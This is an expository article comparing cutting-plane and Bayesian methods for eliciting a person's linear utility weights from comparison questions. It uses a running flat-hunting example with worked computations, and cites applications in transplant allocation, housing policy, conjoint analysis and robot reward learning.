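# Cutting-plane and Bayesian preference elicitation compared: number of questions, guarantees and assumptions

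## The problem: learning a person's utility weights from comparisons

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to learn what they want, so that someone else, often a computer program, can choose or recommend on their behalf. Doctors need it when the right treatment depends on how a patient feels about the possible outcomes. Companies use it to decide which features a new product should have. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people what a system for allocating donor hearts should achieve, then computed an allocation policy from the answers.

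Asking people directly for numbers works badly. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, pointed out that different techniques produce very different results for the same person, and that many people answer inconsistently even after training. A comparison query asks which of two options the person prefers. This is easier to answer, but each answer reveals very little, and people tire after a few dozen questions at most. The choice of questions and the use of the answers therefore both matter a great deal.

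Two families of methods dominate the field, and both usually model preference as a weighted sum. Cutting-plane methods keep the set of all preferences consistent with the answers so far and shrink it with each new answer. Bayesian methods keep a probability distribution over possible preferences and update it after each answer. The two families differ in how many questions they need, what they can guarantee and what they assume about the person answering.

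### Utility as a weighted sum

Suppose every option has scores on d attributes, written x = (x1, …, xd). A linear utility function gives the option the value

u(x) = w·x = w1x1 + w2x2 + … + wdxd,

and the person prefers whichever option has the higher value. The numbers w1, …, wd are the utility weights, which marketing researchers call partworths.

The running example is a person who is looking for a flat and cares about three attributes: a short commute, floor space and quiet. Each flat scores between 0 (the worst on the market) and 1 (the best) on each attribute. The person's true weights are (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), which are hidden from the program that asks the questions. A flat with scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) is worth 0.495 + 0.15 + 0.045 = 0.69 to this person.

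The weights in the example are nonnegative and sum to 1. Scoring each attribute so that more is better makes the weights nonnegative; a lower rent, for instance, would get a higher score. This requires knowing beforehand whether the person prefers more or less of each attribute, as Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) note in *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*.

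The sum of the weights is a convention, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every utility by that number and leaves the ranking of options unchanged. For example, (55, 30, 15) describes the same preferences as (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Rankings depend only on the direction of the vector w, that is, on the ratios between the weights. Fixing the sum selects one vector for each direction. Toubia and colleagues fix it at 100. Zilberstein and colleagues use a sum of 1 in some of their algorithms and a Euclidean length of 1 in others. Converting between the two may increase an error bound by a factor of √d, which matters when comparing published bounds.

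Because the sum is fixed, only d − 1 of the d weights can be chosen freely. The flat-hunter's possible weight vectors form a triangle. Its corners, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are the cases where only one attribute matters.

A weighted sum leaves out interactions, such as quiet mattering more in a small flat than in a large one. Whether real preferences fit the model is an empirical question, but elicitation without any structure quickly becomes impractical. Zilberstein and colleagues prove a result for two people about whom we know only that a higher score never makes an option worse for them. The amount of information needed to reliably find the option with the highest total utility for the pair grows exponentially with the number of attributes in the worst case. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu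 and colleagues (2006) use an intermediate model, a sum of terms that each depend on a small group of attributes. The linear model is the special case in which every group has one attribute.

### From an answer to an inequality

If the person prefers option A to option B, and answers correctly, then w·A is at least as large as w·B. Moving everything to one side gives

w·(A − B) ≥ 0.

The options are known and the weights are not, so this is a linear inequality in w. The weight vectors that satisfy it fill a half-space, the region on one side of the hyperplane w·(A − B) = 0. That hyperplane is the cut, and the person's answer shows which side of it the true weights are on. In the flat-hunter's triangle, a cut is a straight line.

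The first question in the example offers flat A, with scores (1, 0, 0.5), and flat B, with scores (0, 1, 0.5). The difference A − B is (1, −1, 0), so the question tests whether w1 ≥ w2, meaning that commute counts at least as much as space. This person's utility is 0.625 for flat A and 0.375 for flat B, so the answer is yes. The second question offers flats with scores (0.5, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1), and tests whether w2 ≥ w3, meaning that space counts at least as much as quiet. The utilities are 0.575 and 0.425, so the answer is again yes.

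The inequality depends only on the difference between the two options, so many pairs of flats produce the same cut. The questioner can move the cut by changing the size of the trade-off. If flat A were only 0.5 better on commute and still 1 worse on space, the question would test whether w1 ≥ 2w2, and the flat-hunter would choose B, because w1 is 0.55 and 2w2 is 0.60. A question without a trade-off is wasted, because if A is better on every attribute, all the weight vectors in the triangle predict the same answer.

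Some questionnaires ask the person to choose from J options, which yields J − 1 inequalities, one for each option passed over. Some also let the person reply that two options are equally good. That reply turns the inequality into an equation, so the true weights lie on the cut itself.

### Two records of what the answers reveal

The feasible set consists of all weight vectors consistent with the answers so far. It starts as the whole triangle, and each answer removes the part on the wrong side of a cut. Since it is an intersection of half-spaces, it is always a convex region with flat sides (a polyhedron). The set contains no information about which of its members are more plausible.

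The posterior is a probability distribution over weight vectors. It starts as a prior, which may be uniform or based on what earlier respondents wanted. After each answer, Bayes' rule shifts probability towards the weight vectors that made that answer likely, so one part of the triangle can become ten times as probable as another. This requires someone to supply both the prior and a rule for how likely each answer is. The update can also be hard to compute. According to *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, it often requires integration in many dimensions, while the polyhedron has a simple geometric interpretation.

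### Response models

People sometimes pick the option that their own weights rank lower because they misread a description, lose patience or value the two options almost equally. Such an answer is a response error. A response model is an assumption about what answers to expect from a person with given true weights. Four response models recur in the literature.

Under the error-free model the person always chooses the option with the higher utility. Most proofs about the number of questions rest on it.

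Under the constant error rate model, a person chooses the better of two options with a fixed probability α′ and the worse one with probability 1 − α′. With J options, the J − 1 inferior ones share the probability 1 − α′ equally. Setting α′ = 1 gives the error-free model. Toubia and colleagues chose this form largely because it keeps the computation feasible, and they acknowledge that real error rates may depend on how close the options are.

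In the bounded error margin model, which uses no probabilities, Zilberstein and colleagues assume that if a person chooses A over B, then w·(A − B) ≥ −δ for some small positive number δ. The person can therefore err only when the utilities of the two options differ by δ or less.

The logit model makes errors steadily rarer as the gap in utility widens. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·(A − B))),

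where β measures how consistently the person answers. At β = 0 every answer is a coin toss, and as β grows the model approaches the error-free one. The length of the weight vector, which rankings cannot reveal, matters again here, because doubling all the weights has the same effect on the probabilities as doubling β. With the weights scaled to sum to 1, β has to be set or estimated separately.

The two questions about flats show how much these models differ. The gap in utility is 0.25 in the first question and 0.15 in the second. The values of α′, δ and β below are for illustration only.

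| Response model | Commute against space (gap 0.25) | Space against quiet (gap 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | yes, with certainty | yes, with certainty |
| Constant error rate, α′ = 0.9 | yes with probability 0.90 | yes with probability 0.90 |
| Bounded error margin, δ = 0.2 | yes, with certainty | either answer possible |
| Logit, β = 10 | yes with probability 0.92 | yes with probability 0.82 |

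Chajewska and colleagues observe that answers are least reliable near the point of indifference. This supports the logit and bounded-margin models over a constant error rate, at least as descriptions of people.

The choice of response model is separate from the choice between a feasible set and a posterior. Chajewska and colleagues keep a probability distribution but treat each answer as a hard constraint on it, which assumes no errors. Zilberstein and colleagues keep a feasible set but can tolerate errors up to the margin δ. So comparing a cutting-plane method that assumes error-free answers with a Bayesian method that uses a logit model tests two differences at once.

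### What counts as success

Researchers in this field pursue different goals, and a method that does well on one of them may do poorly on another.

Some researchers want accurate weights. Zilberstein and colleagues need them because an optimiser will use the weights to search through allocation policies, and which policies are feasible will change with donor supply and clinical practice. They therefore ask about hypothetical outcomes, whether or not any current policy can achieve them. Accurate weights are the most demanding goal and the most reusable result. If attribute scores lie between 0 and 1 and the absolute errors in the weights sum to ε, then the estimated utility of any option is off by at most ε, and the option that looks best has a true utility at most 2ε below that of the best option.

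Market researchers mostly want accurate predictions of choices. In a field experiment with more than 2,200 wine consumers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand, Toubia and colleagues judged their methods by how well the methods predicted what people chose. A badly estimated weight does little harm to prediction if the products on sale hardly differ on that attribute. But even perfect knowledge of the weights does not give perfect predictions when people make errors. In the logit row of the table, nobody could predict the answer about space and quiet correctly more than 82 percent of the time.

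The remaining goal, a good final decision, can require far less information. Suppose only two flats are available, with scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6, 0.5). The utility of the first flat, which has the better commute, exceeds that of the second by 0.5w1 − 0.1w2 − 0.2w3. If w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3, this difference is at least 0.2w1, which is positive. So if the two answers already given are correct, they settle the choice, even though they fit weights as different as (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and (0.90, 0.06, 0.04). Boutilier and colleagues argue on such grounds that questions should be chosen for their effect on the decision, since preferences among unavailable options have no direct bearing on it. Chajewska and colleagues use the same idea in their stopping rule, which ends the questions once the expected loss from acting on the current recommendation falls below a chosen threshold.

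### Origins

Marketing researchers were the first to work on this problem. In the early 1970s, Paul Green and Vithala Rao introduced marketing to conjoint analysis, which estimates partworths from people's judgements of whole products. Soon afterwards, V. Srinivasan and Allan Shocker published Linmap, which estimates partworths by linear programming, the standard technique for optimising under linear constraints (Toubia, Evgeniou and Hauser, *Optimization-Based and Machine-Learning Methods for Conjoint Analysis*). In choice-based conjoint analysis, respondents see two or more product profiles and pick one. *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Toubia, Hauser and Simester, 2004) describes this form as one of the most widely adopted methods in market research.

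Decision analysts had a different reason to use the feasible set. They advised managers and officials who could not, or would not, state exact weights. In *A model of multiattribute decisionmaking and trade-off weight determination under uncertainty*, White, Sage and Dozono (1984) let the decision-maker specify a set containing the weights, then used direct preferences between alternatives to narrow it. They also gave procedures for locating the conflict when the stated preferences contradicted one another. This line of work became known as ISMAUT, short for imprecisely specified multiattribute utility theory.

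The project that produced White, Sage and Dozono's paper also produced a decision-support program that applied the idea, described in *Development of a Mixed Scanning Interactive System for Decision Support* (Sage and White, 1984). A user could enter a weight as a range. With a feature named inverse aiding, the user could instead rank whole alternatives, and a linear program computed the bounds on the weights that the ranking implied. In one worked example with four alternatives and three attributes, the user's weight ranges of 0.1 to 0.2, 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.3 to 0.7 were enough to identify the best alternative.

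The Bayesian approach to eliciting utilities took shape in artificial intelligence research with Chajewska and colleagues. Their test case was prenatal diagnosis, where tests carry a risk of miscarriage and the right choice depends heavily on how the patient feels about that risk and about having a child with Down's syndrome. Clinical practice often applied one utility function to everybody, and so recommended testing to all women above 35. Chajewska and colleagues instead treated each patient's utilities as random variables, with a prior that could come from databases of earlier patients' utilities, and asked the question they expected to improve the decision most. Their questions were standard gambles, in which the patient chooses between getting an outcome for certain and a lottery over the best and worst outcomes, so each answer bounded the utility of a single outcome.

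That work had a rule for choosing the next question, but ISMAUT had no comparable one. Wang and Boutilier remark in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion* that ISMAUT researchers had not studied in depth how to generate questions. From 2003 onwards, marketing researchers developed polyhedral methods, which use the shape of the feasible set to decide what to ask next.

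## The case for shrinking a feasible set

Polyhedral methods appeal to researchers who want every conclusion about a person to follow from that person's answers. A posterior also depends on a prior, and Boutilier and colleagues argue that reasonable priors over the utilities of a wide class of users are often very difficult to develop. Computing with such priors also requires approximations, which in their view undermines the Bayesian approach's theoretical advantage. Bounds on utilities are easier to obtain and maintain. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) uses a feasible set for similar reasons, since it avoids estimating distributions and performing difficult Bayesian updates.

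Their application is choosing a policy for allocating scarce housing in Los Angeles, where more than 66,000 people are homeless on any given night and fewer than 23,000 housing units became available over a year. Because the stakes are high, they want a recommendation whose performance they can guarantee whatever the policy-maker's preferences turn out to be. Boutilier and colleagues describe the same demand in procurement, where some clients of automated elicitation did not want to "leave money on the table", even if the odds of doing so were low. These clients wanted a guaranteed limit on what they could have saved by answering more questions.

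### Reading conclusions off the set

Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, defined two terms for this kind of reasoning. One option is necessarily at least as good as another if its value is at least as high under every value function compatible with the answers, and possibly at least as good if this holds under at least one such function. Each value function is a sum of non-decreasing curves, one per attribute, and the weighted sum is a special case.

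The flat-hunter's two answers, w1 ≥ w2 and w2 ≥ w3, leave a small triangle of weight vectors with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The difference in utility between two flats is linear in the weights, so its smallest and largest values over the triangle occur at corners. The answers already settled the choice between two flats because the one with the better commute is ahead at every corner, which makes it a case of necessary preference. For flats with scores (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.9, 0.5), the differences at the corners are 0.50, −0.10 and −0.07, so either flat could be better and choosing between them requires another answer.

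Undecided pairs like this one show what is still unknown. Before the person answers anything, one option is necessarily preferred to another only if it is at least as good on every attribute. Each informative comparison adds necessary conclusions and removes possible ones, so the two rankings converge. Greco and colleagues intended people to look at the necessary ranking between questions and extend or contradict it. They object to methods that pick one compatible value function to represent the person, because the choice is either arbitrary or left to the decision-maker, who may find it difficult.

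The geometry is also easy to explain, which some Bayesians value too. Vayanos and colleagues credit a later Bayesian method with preserving some of the polyhedral method's interpretability.

### The polyhedral method

A feasible set records the answers, but the questioner still needs a rule for choosing questions. Toubia and Hauser published a well-known one in 2004. The flat-hunter example can illustrate it, starting after the first answer. That answer shows only that w1 ≥ w2, so the feasible set has corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

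The starting polyhedron contains all nonnegative weights that sum to a fixed total and satisfy any other reliable constraints. For example, high picture quality in a camera must be worth at least as much as medium picture quality. Managers' judgement or a pretest can supply further constraints.

The program finds the analytic centre, the point that maximises the product of its distances to the constraints. The flat-hunter's set has four constraints, w1 ≥ 0, w2 ≥ 0, w3 ≥ 0 and w1 − w2 ≥ 0, so the program maximises w1 · w2 · w3 · (w1 − w2). The solution is about (0.59, 0.16, 0.25), which is also the working estimate of the weights.

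The centre of gravity of the same set is (0.50, 0.17, 0.33). The two centres differ because the analytic centre depends on how the questioner writes the constraints. Here w1 ≥ 0 follows from w1 ≥ w2 and w2 ≥ 0, so it is redundant, but it still moves the analytic centre away from the line w1 = 0. Without this constraint, the two centres would coincide.

**Approximating ellipsoid.** The next step requires the direction in which the set is longest. Finding the longest line segment inside a polyhedron means listing all its corners, which is impractical with many attributes. Toubia and Hauser instead use a theorem by the mathematician G. Sonnevend, which approximates the polyhedron by an ellipsoid around the analytic centre c. The ellipsoid depends on the matrix

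H = Σ aᵢaᵢᵀ / sᵢ²,

where aᵢ holds the coefficients of constraint i and sᵢ is the slack, the amount by which c satisfies that constraint. Constraints close to the centre have little slack and contribute most to H. The points with (w − c)ᵀH(w − c) ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid that fits inside the polyhedron. With m constraints, replacing the 1 by m(m − 1) gives a larger ellipsoid that contains the whole polyhedron.

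The ellipsoid is longest along the eigenvector of H with the smallest eigenvalue. In the example this direction is about (0.69, 0.03, −0.72), which trades commute against quiet and leaves the second weight almost unchanged. The line through the centre in this direction meets the boundary of the set at the weight vectors (0.83, 0.17, 0) and (0.14, 0.14, 0.72). These describe one person who cares mostly about commute and another who cares mostly about quiet, both of whom would have given the first answer.

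**The two options.** The program designs the best flat for each of these two people, subject to a budget. Without a budget both would choose a flat that is perfect on every attribute. The price of each attribute is its weight at the analytic centre, so the program solves

maximise v·x subject to c·x ≤ M,

once for each extreme weight vector v. With attributes that are either present or absent, this is a knapsack problem, the standard problem of packing the most value into a limited capacity.

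Suppose flats can have any scores between 0 and 1 and M is 0.25. The commuter's best flat is then (0.42, 0, 0) and the quiet-lover's is (0, 0, 1). Both use up the budget, so both are worth 0.25 at the analytic centre, and the cut between them passes through it. Real products have discrete features that rarely use up the budget exactly, so the cut passes only near the centre. Toubia and Hauser use weights that sum to 100 and draw M at random between 0 and 50. If the options are identical, they redraw M up to 30 times, and they stop asking questions if no draw gives distinct options.

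The flat-hunter's true utilities are 0.23 for the commuter's flat and 0.15 for the quiet one, so they pick the commuter's flat. The program adds the constraint 0.42w1 ≥ w3 and repeats the cycle from the new analytic centre.

Toubia and Hauser's questionnaires offered four options at a time. To create these, the program uses the two longest axes, which give four extreme weight vectors, one for each option.

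### Choice balance and post-choice symmetry

Two rules explain this design. Choice balance requires that all answers to a question be about equally likely, which the method approximates by cutting through the centre of the feasible set. Post-choice symmetry requires that the resulting pieces be compact, which the method approximates by cutting across the set's longest axis. Toubia and Hauser also require that no option dominate another and that every possible answer remove part of the set, both of which a cut through the centre guarantees.

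Choice balance shrinks the set quickly. Suppose a question divides the set into pieces with shares π1, π2, … of its size, and every point in the set is equally likely to be the true one. Then π1² + π2² + … is the expected share left after the answer. With two pieces, the expected share is smallest when they are equal, and it is then one half.

The example's second question, which compares space with quiet, breaks the rule. Its cut, the line w2 = w3, misses the set's centre of gravity, where w2 is 1/6 and w3 is 1/3. It splits the remaining area into one third, where space counts more, and two thirds, where quiet counts more. The expected share left is 1/9 + 4/9 = 5/9, slightly worse than one half. The flat-hunter's answer happened to select the smaller piece, and because the first question had halved the full triangle, the two answers together leave one sixth of it.

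Area alone is a poor guide to how precisely the weights are known. The diameter, the greatest distance between two points of the set, limits how far any estimate in the set can be from the true weights. It starts at 1.41, the side of the full triangle. The first answer does not reduce it, because (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) both remain feasible. The second answer reduces it to 0.82, the distance from (1, 0, 0) to (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A triangle of the original shape with one sixth of the area would have a diameter of only 0.58. The feasible set has a larger diameter because it is elongated.

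Post-choice symmetry is meant to prevent this. According to Toubia and colleagues (2007), it minimises the maximum uncertainty about any combination of partworths. The question about space and quiet breaks this rule too. Its cut runs through the corner (1, 0, 0), one end of the set's longest side, so it leaves that side whole. If the person had answered that quiet counts more, the diameter would still be 1.41.

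A feasible set can be used without a prior, but calculating its expected size assumes one, because it treats all points in the set as equally likely. Toubia and colleagues showed that the 2004 method is equivalent to Bayesian updating with a uniform prior and error-free answers, since the posterior is then uniform over the feasible set. Choice balance can also be justified without probabilities, because an even split minimises the size of the largest piece an answer can leave. The necessary conclusions of Greco and colleagues need no prior either, but they do need a starting set that contains the true weights.

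Toubia and Hauser argue that balanced questions rarely make people choose between options they value almost equally, which could be tiresome. The options are about equally good only for someone whose weights lie at the analytic centre, and most people's weights lie elsewhere. The researchers observed no fatigue in a study of 354 people who each answered 12 questions about executive education programmes.

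The same study tested whether the questions were balanced in practice. After i questions, the analytic centre fits all i answers. If the other 12 − i questions are balanced, it should predict a quarter of them correctly, since each offered four options. The observed hit rates closely followed this pattern, with an adjusted R² of 0.997. The perfect fit to past answers doesn't show that the weights were accurate, because each question divides the interior of the set, which leaves some weights that fit whatever the person answers.

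### The analytic-centre cutting-plane method

The analytic-centre method of Zilberstein and colleagues applies the same two rules more directly. It adapts a convex optimisation technique that Atkinson and Vaidya published in 1995. The outcomes that people compare are hypothetical, so the program can choose the outcomes' scores freely and cut exactly through the centre. People may also reply that two outcomes are too close to rank.

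For each clear preference, let a be the scores of the preferred option minus those of the other. Let S⁺ be the collection of these differences and S⁰ the collection of differences for pairs that were too close to call. The analytic centre minimises the barrier function

Φ(w) = −Σᵢ log wᵢ − Σ_{a in S⁺} log(a·w + δ) − Σ_{a in S⁰} [log(δ − a·w) + log(δ + a·w)]

over weights that sum to 1. Each logarithm corresponds to one wall of the feasible set. As w approaches a wall, the expression inside the logarithm approaches zero and Φ rises without limit, so the minimum lies well inside. The error margin δ moves each wall outwards, so that slightly wrong answers do not exclude the true weights. If δ is 0, a reply of "too close to call" becomes an equation instead of a pair of walls. The program finds the minimum with Newton's method. Before any answers, it is the point where all weights are equal.

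The program chooses a direction using H, the matrix of the barrier's second derivatives at its minimum. The barrier curves steeply towards nearby boundaries and gently in directions with more room. The program therefore looks for the unit vector d that minimises the curvature dᵀHd, subject to d·w̄ = 0, where w̄ is the analytic centre. With δ = 0 and no ties, H is the same matrix that defines Sonnevend's ellipsoid, so both methods look for roughly the same long direction.

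To turn d into a question, the program rescales the analytic centre to length 1, giving b = w̄/‖w̄‖, and moves a short distance τ from it in both directions:

x⁺ = (b + τd)/‖b + τd‖ and x⁻ = (b − τd)/‖b − τd‖.

The difference between these options is a multiple of d, and d·w̄ = 0, so the options are equally good at the analytic centre and the cut passes through it. The questioner chooses the distance γ between the options, and the step is then τ = γ/√(4 − γ²), shortened if necessary to keep all scores positive. Starting near b avoids extreme options that score on only one attribute, such as the two flats that the polyhedral method produced above.

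In the flat-hunter's case after the first answer, with δ = 0, the direction d is about (0.38, 0.04, −0.92). At a distance of γ = 0.5, the program offers flats with scores (0.96, 0.24, 0.13) and (0.77, 0.22, 0.60). The question is whether a modest gain in commute is worth a large loss of quiet. The cut is 0.41w1 + 0.05w2 = w3, almost the same as the polyhedral method's 0.42w1 = w3. The table compares this question with the second question the person actually answered. "Yes" means choosing the less quiet flat, as this person's weights imply for both questions.

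| | Space against quiet | Analytic-centre question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the area left after yes | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Share of the area left after no | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Diameter after yes | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Diameter after no | 1.41 | 1.00 |
| Difference in true utility between the flats | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The analytic-centre question leaves a larger area but a smaller diameter after a yes, and both are smaller after a no. But the choice is harder, because the two flats differ in true utility by only 0.04. Moving them as far apart as positive scores allow would raise the difference only to 0.06. A person who makes mistakes on close choices is therefore more likely to make one here.

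The program stops asking when the diameter of the feasible set is at most a chosen ε. At that point every weight vector in the set is within ε of the true one, as long as no answer was wrong by more than δ. Zilberstein and colleagues compute a box around the set and use its diagonal, an upper bound on the diameter, in place of the diameter. After the flat-hunter's two original answers, the box runs from 0.33 to 1 for commute, from 0 to 0.50 for space and from 0 to 0.33 for quiet. Its diagonal is 0.90, compared with a true diameter of 0.82. The overestimate may lead to a few extra questions, but it cannot make the program stop too early.

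The heart-transplant study had six attributes and required a diameter of about 0.02. The method has no advance bound on the number of questions and can stall when the required diameter is this small, so Zilberstein and colleagues used it for at most 30 questions before switching to a procedure with a proven bound.

### Extensions and the problem of convergence

*Modified Polyhedral Method to Elicit Shape-Free Utility and Reduction of Conservatism* (2025) extends the polyhedral method from weighted sums to nonlinear utility functions, such as the utility of money. It approximates the utility curve with straight segments and treats the rise over each segment as an unknown weight. Expected utility is linear in these weights, so each choice between lotteries still cuts the feasible set along a hyperplane.

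*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (2026) applies the approach to cumulative prospect theory, a model in which people also distort probabilities. It proves that, under a mild condition, the cut passes exactly through the analytic centre. It also proves that the feasible set shrinks with further questions, although shrinking alone does not guarantee that the set converges to a single point.

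*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) gives two reasons why nobody has proved that the 2004 method converges to the true weights. The first is that the budget problems determine the options, and the options determine the cut, so the cut need not be perpendicular to the longest axis and successive cuts may be nearly parallel. In the flat-hunter's example, the cut is about 11 degrees from perpendicular with a budget of 0.25 and about 32 degrees with a budget of 0.5. The second reason is that the ellipsoid around the analytic centre does not minimise the greatest distance from its centre to a point of the set, so a cut does not guarantee a fixed reduction in diameter.

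Their remedy is to choose the cut before the question. Suppose the cut should pass through a point c and be perpendicular to a direction α. In a notation slightly simpler than theirs, the two options should differ on each attribute i by

Aᵢ − Bᵢ = αᵢ − α·c.

Because the weights sum to 1, w·(A − B) then equals α·(w − c), which is zero exactly on the desired cut. For the flat-hunter, comparing flats with scores (0.46, 0, 0) and (0, 0.21, 0.95) cuts through the analytic centre exactly across the longest axis. Many other pairs produce the same cut. Wei and colleagues recommend pairs that people can compare easily, with round numbers and moderate scores.

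They also replace the analytic centre with the centre of the smallest ball that contains the feasible set. Each round makes d − 1 mutually perpendicular cuts through that point, one for each dimension of the set. The ball is guaranteed to shrink by a fixed proportion per round, which bounds the number of questions in advance. They acknowledge that committing to a full round of cuts may shrink the set less per question on average.

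## The case for keeping a posterior

A feasible set is useful only while it contains the true weights. If the flat-hunter picks the wrong flat once, the cut removes the true weights, and no later answer can restore them. The polyhedral method then converges on the wrong region, and its estimate can at best reach the edge nearest the true weights. Toubia and colleagues warn that errors in the early questions are especially harmful. An error margin helps only if the mistake was small. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, add that such methods give people no chance to revise their opinions.

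Bayesians therefore want an answer to make some weights less probable but none impossible. They also want to use what is known about other people. If most earlier flat-hunters cared mainly about their commute, the next one probably does too. Even if nobody made mistakes, Bayesians would still consider some of the weights that fit the answers more probable than others. The weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) both fit the flat-hunter's two answers, but few people care almost exclusively about their commute.

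### Two answers with a 10 percent error rate

Suppose the prior is uniform over the triangle of possible weights, and the person answers each question correctly with probability 0.9. The person answered yes to both questions, whether w1 ≥ w2 and whether w2 ≥ w3. The three weights have six possible orders, each covering one sixth of the triangle. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each order by the probability of the observed answers under that order, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

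| Order of importance | Correct answers | Probability of two yes answers | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commute, space, quiet | yes, yes | 0.81 | 69% |
| Commute, quiet, space | yes, no | 0.09 | 7.6% |
| Quiet, commute, space | yes, no | 0.09 | 7.6% |
| Space, commute, quiet | no, yes | 0.09 | 7.6% |
| Space, quiet, commute | no, yes | 0.09 | 7.6% |
| Quiet, space, commute | no, no | 0.01 | 0.8% |

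The third column sums to 1.18, so the order w1 ≥ w2 ≥ w3 has probability 0.81/1.18, or about 69 percent. The feasible-set method treats this order as certain.

The second answer also lowers the probability that commute counts at least as much as space, from 90 percent after the first answer to 84 percent. This is because the person has now indicated that space matters more than quiet, which raises the estimated importance of space relative to commute.

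The posterior average is (0.52, 0.30, 0.18), while the centre of gravity of the feasible set is (0.61, 0.28, 0.11). The posterior average is closer to equal weights because it allows for errors. Here it is also closer to the true weights, (0.55, 0.30, 0.15), but for a person with weights of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the centre of gravity would have been the better estimate.

If the person had answered the second question wrongly, the true order would still have had a probability of 5 percent, and later answers could have raised it again. A main argument for Bayesian inference in *Preference Construction* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is that a mistaken answer cannot exclude the person's true preferences.

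This posterior still has a geometric interpretation. A person who is right 90 percent of the time is equivalent to one who answers truthfully with probability 0.8 and otherwise tosses a coin. The posterior is therefore a weighted average of uniform distributions over four feasible sets, based on both answers, only the first, only the second, or neither. Toubia and colleagues use this result to extend the polyhedral method. Each question doubles the number of sets, so they keep only the most important ones. They also simplify the averaging by assuming that all questions are balanced, which in the example would give 75 percent instead of 69.

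### Bayes' rule with a logit model and a normal prior

A common alternative to a constant error rate and a uniform prior combines the logit model with a multivariate normal prior, which has a mean vector μ₀ and a covariance matrix Σ₀. Let Aₖ be the option the person chose in question k and Bₖ the one they rejected. Bayes' rule then gives

p(w | answers) = (1/C) · N(w; μ₀, Σ₀) · Πₖ 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(Aₖ − Bₖ))),

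where N is the normal density and C is the constant that makes the total probability 1. The length of w takes over the role of β, so with β = 10 the flat-hunter's true weights become (5.5, 3.0, 1.5). A normal prior also gives some probability to negative weights.

The formula is short but hard to compute with. The probability of a choice is an S-shaped function of w·(Aₖ − Bₖ), and a normal density multiplied by such a curve is no longer normal. Each new question multiplies in another curve, usually in a different direction. Computing the posterior mean, the posterior covariance or C then requires an integral over all d weights, which has no simple formula. Wang and colleagues face the same problem with a uniform prior. If people could report differences in utility as numbers, which contain much more information than choices, and the noise were normally distributed, a normal prior would lead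 to a normal posterior and each update would take only some matrix algebra.

Researchers therefore approximate the posterior. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw thousands of weight vectors whose frequencies match it. Variational methods find the distribution closest to it within a simple family. Bourdache and colleagues treat the person's perceived utility difference as a hidden variable. Their program draws plausible values for this variable given the person's answer, then updates the weights as if each value were known, which makes the posterior for each value normal and easy to compute.

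### Where the prior comes from

Market researchers often run a pretest. Before their wine study, Toubia and colleagues surveyed 66 people and used the results to set the error rate. They also propose a population prior that matches each feature's typical importance among respondents.

Hierarchical Bayes estimates the preferences of the population and of each individual together. In the version that Denis Sauré and Juan Pablo Vielma use in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, each person's weights come from a normal distribution around an unknown population mean, which has its own prior. Everyone's answers help to estimate that mean, and the estimate informs each person's posterior. After only a few answers, a person's estimate is close to the population mean, but many consistent answers move it towards that person's own preferences. In simulations by Toubia and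 colleagues, hierarchical Bayes gave the most accurate estimates in three of four settings, even when the polyhedral method had chosen the questions.

A population prior can change the conclusion a lot. Suppose 60 percent of earlier flat-hunters had the order commute, space, quiet, and the other five orders had 8 percent each. The same two answers would then raise the probability of this order to 94 percent instead of 69. If only 5 percent had this order and the other five were equally common, the probability would be 37 percent.

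Prior information can also come from the same person. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study robots that first watch a person demonstrate a task and then ask comparison queries. People demonstrating a task often neglect some of its features, such as how close a mug of coffee comes to a bystander. Under a standard prior, this neglect would count as evidence that the feature does not matter. Their Gaussian prior instead follows the demonstrations on well-taught features, is flat on neglected ones and stays near zero on irrelevant ones. The robot's questions then concentrate on the neglected features. In simulations with few questions, this prior outperformed the standard one by up to 30.8 percent.

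These methods address part of Boutilier and colleagues' objection that reasonable priors are hard to develop, but the methods need data. Sauré and Vielma acknowledge that a working prior may not be available in practice, and suggest obtaining one in a first stage.

### Volume removal and information gain

Robotics researchers have studied closely how to choose the next question. They score a robot's possible trajectories with a reward function, a weighted sum of features such as speed and distance from obstacles. Learning its weights is the same problem as learning utility weights. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of trajectories in a driving task. Their program generated each pair to remove as much volume as possible from the distribution over weights, and it learned faster than methods that did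 not choose their questions actively.

Volume removal extends choice balance to people who make errors. Each answer scales down the probability of every weight vector that made that answer unlikely. The total probability then falls below 1 until Bayes' rule rescales it, and the program picks the question with the largest expected loss of probability. If π1 and π2 now stand for the predicted probabilities of the two answers, the expected loss is 1 − (π1² + π2²), so balanced questions again score best.

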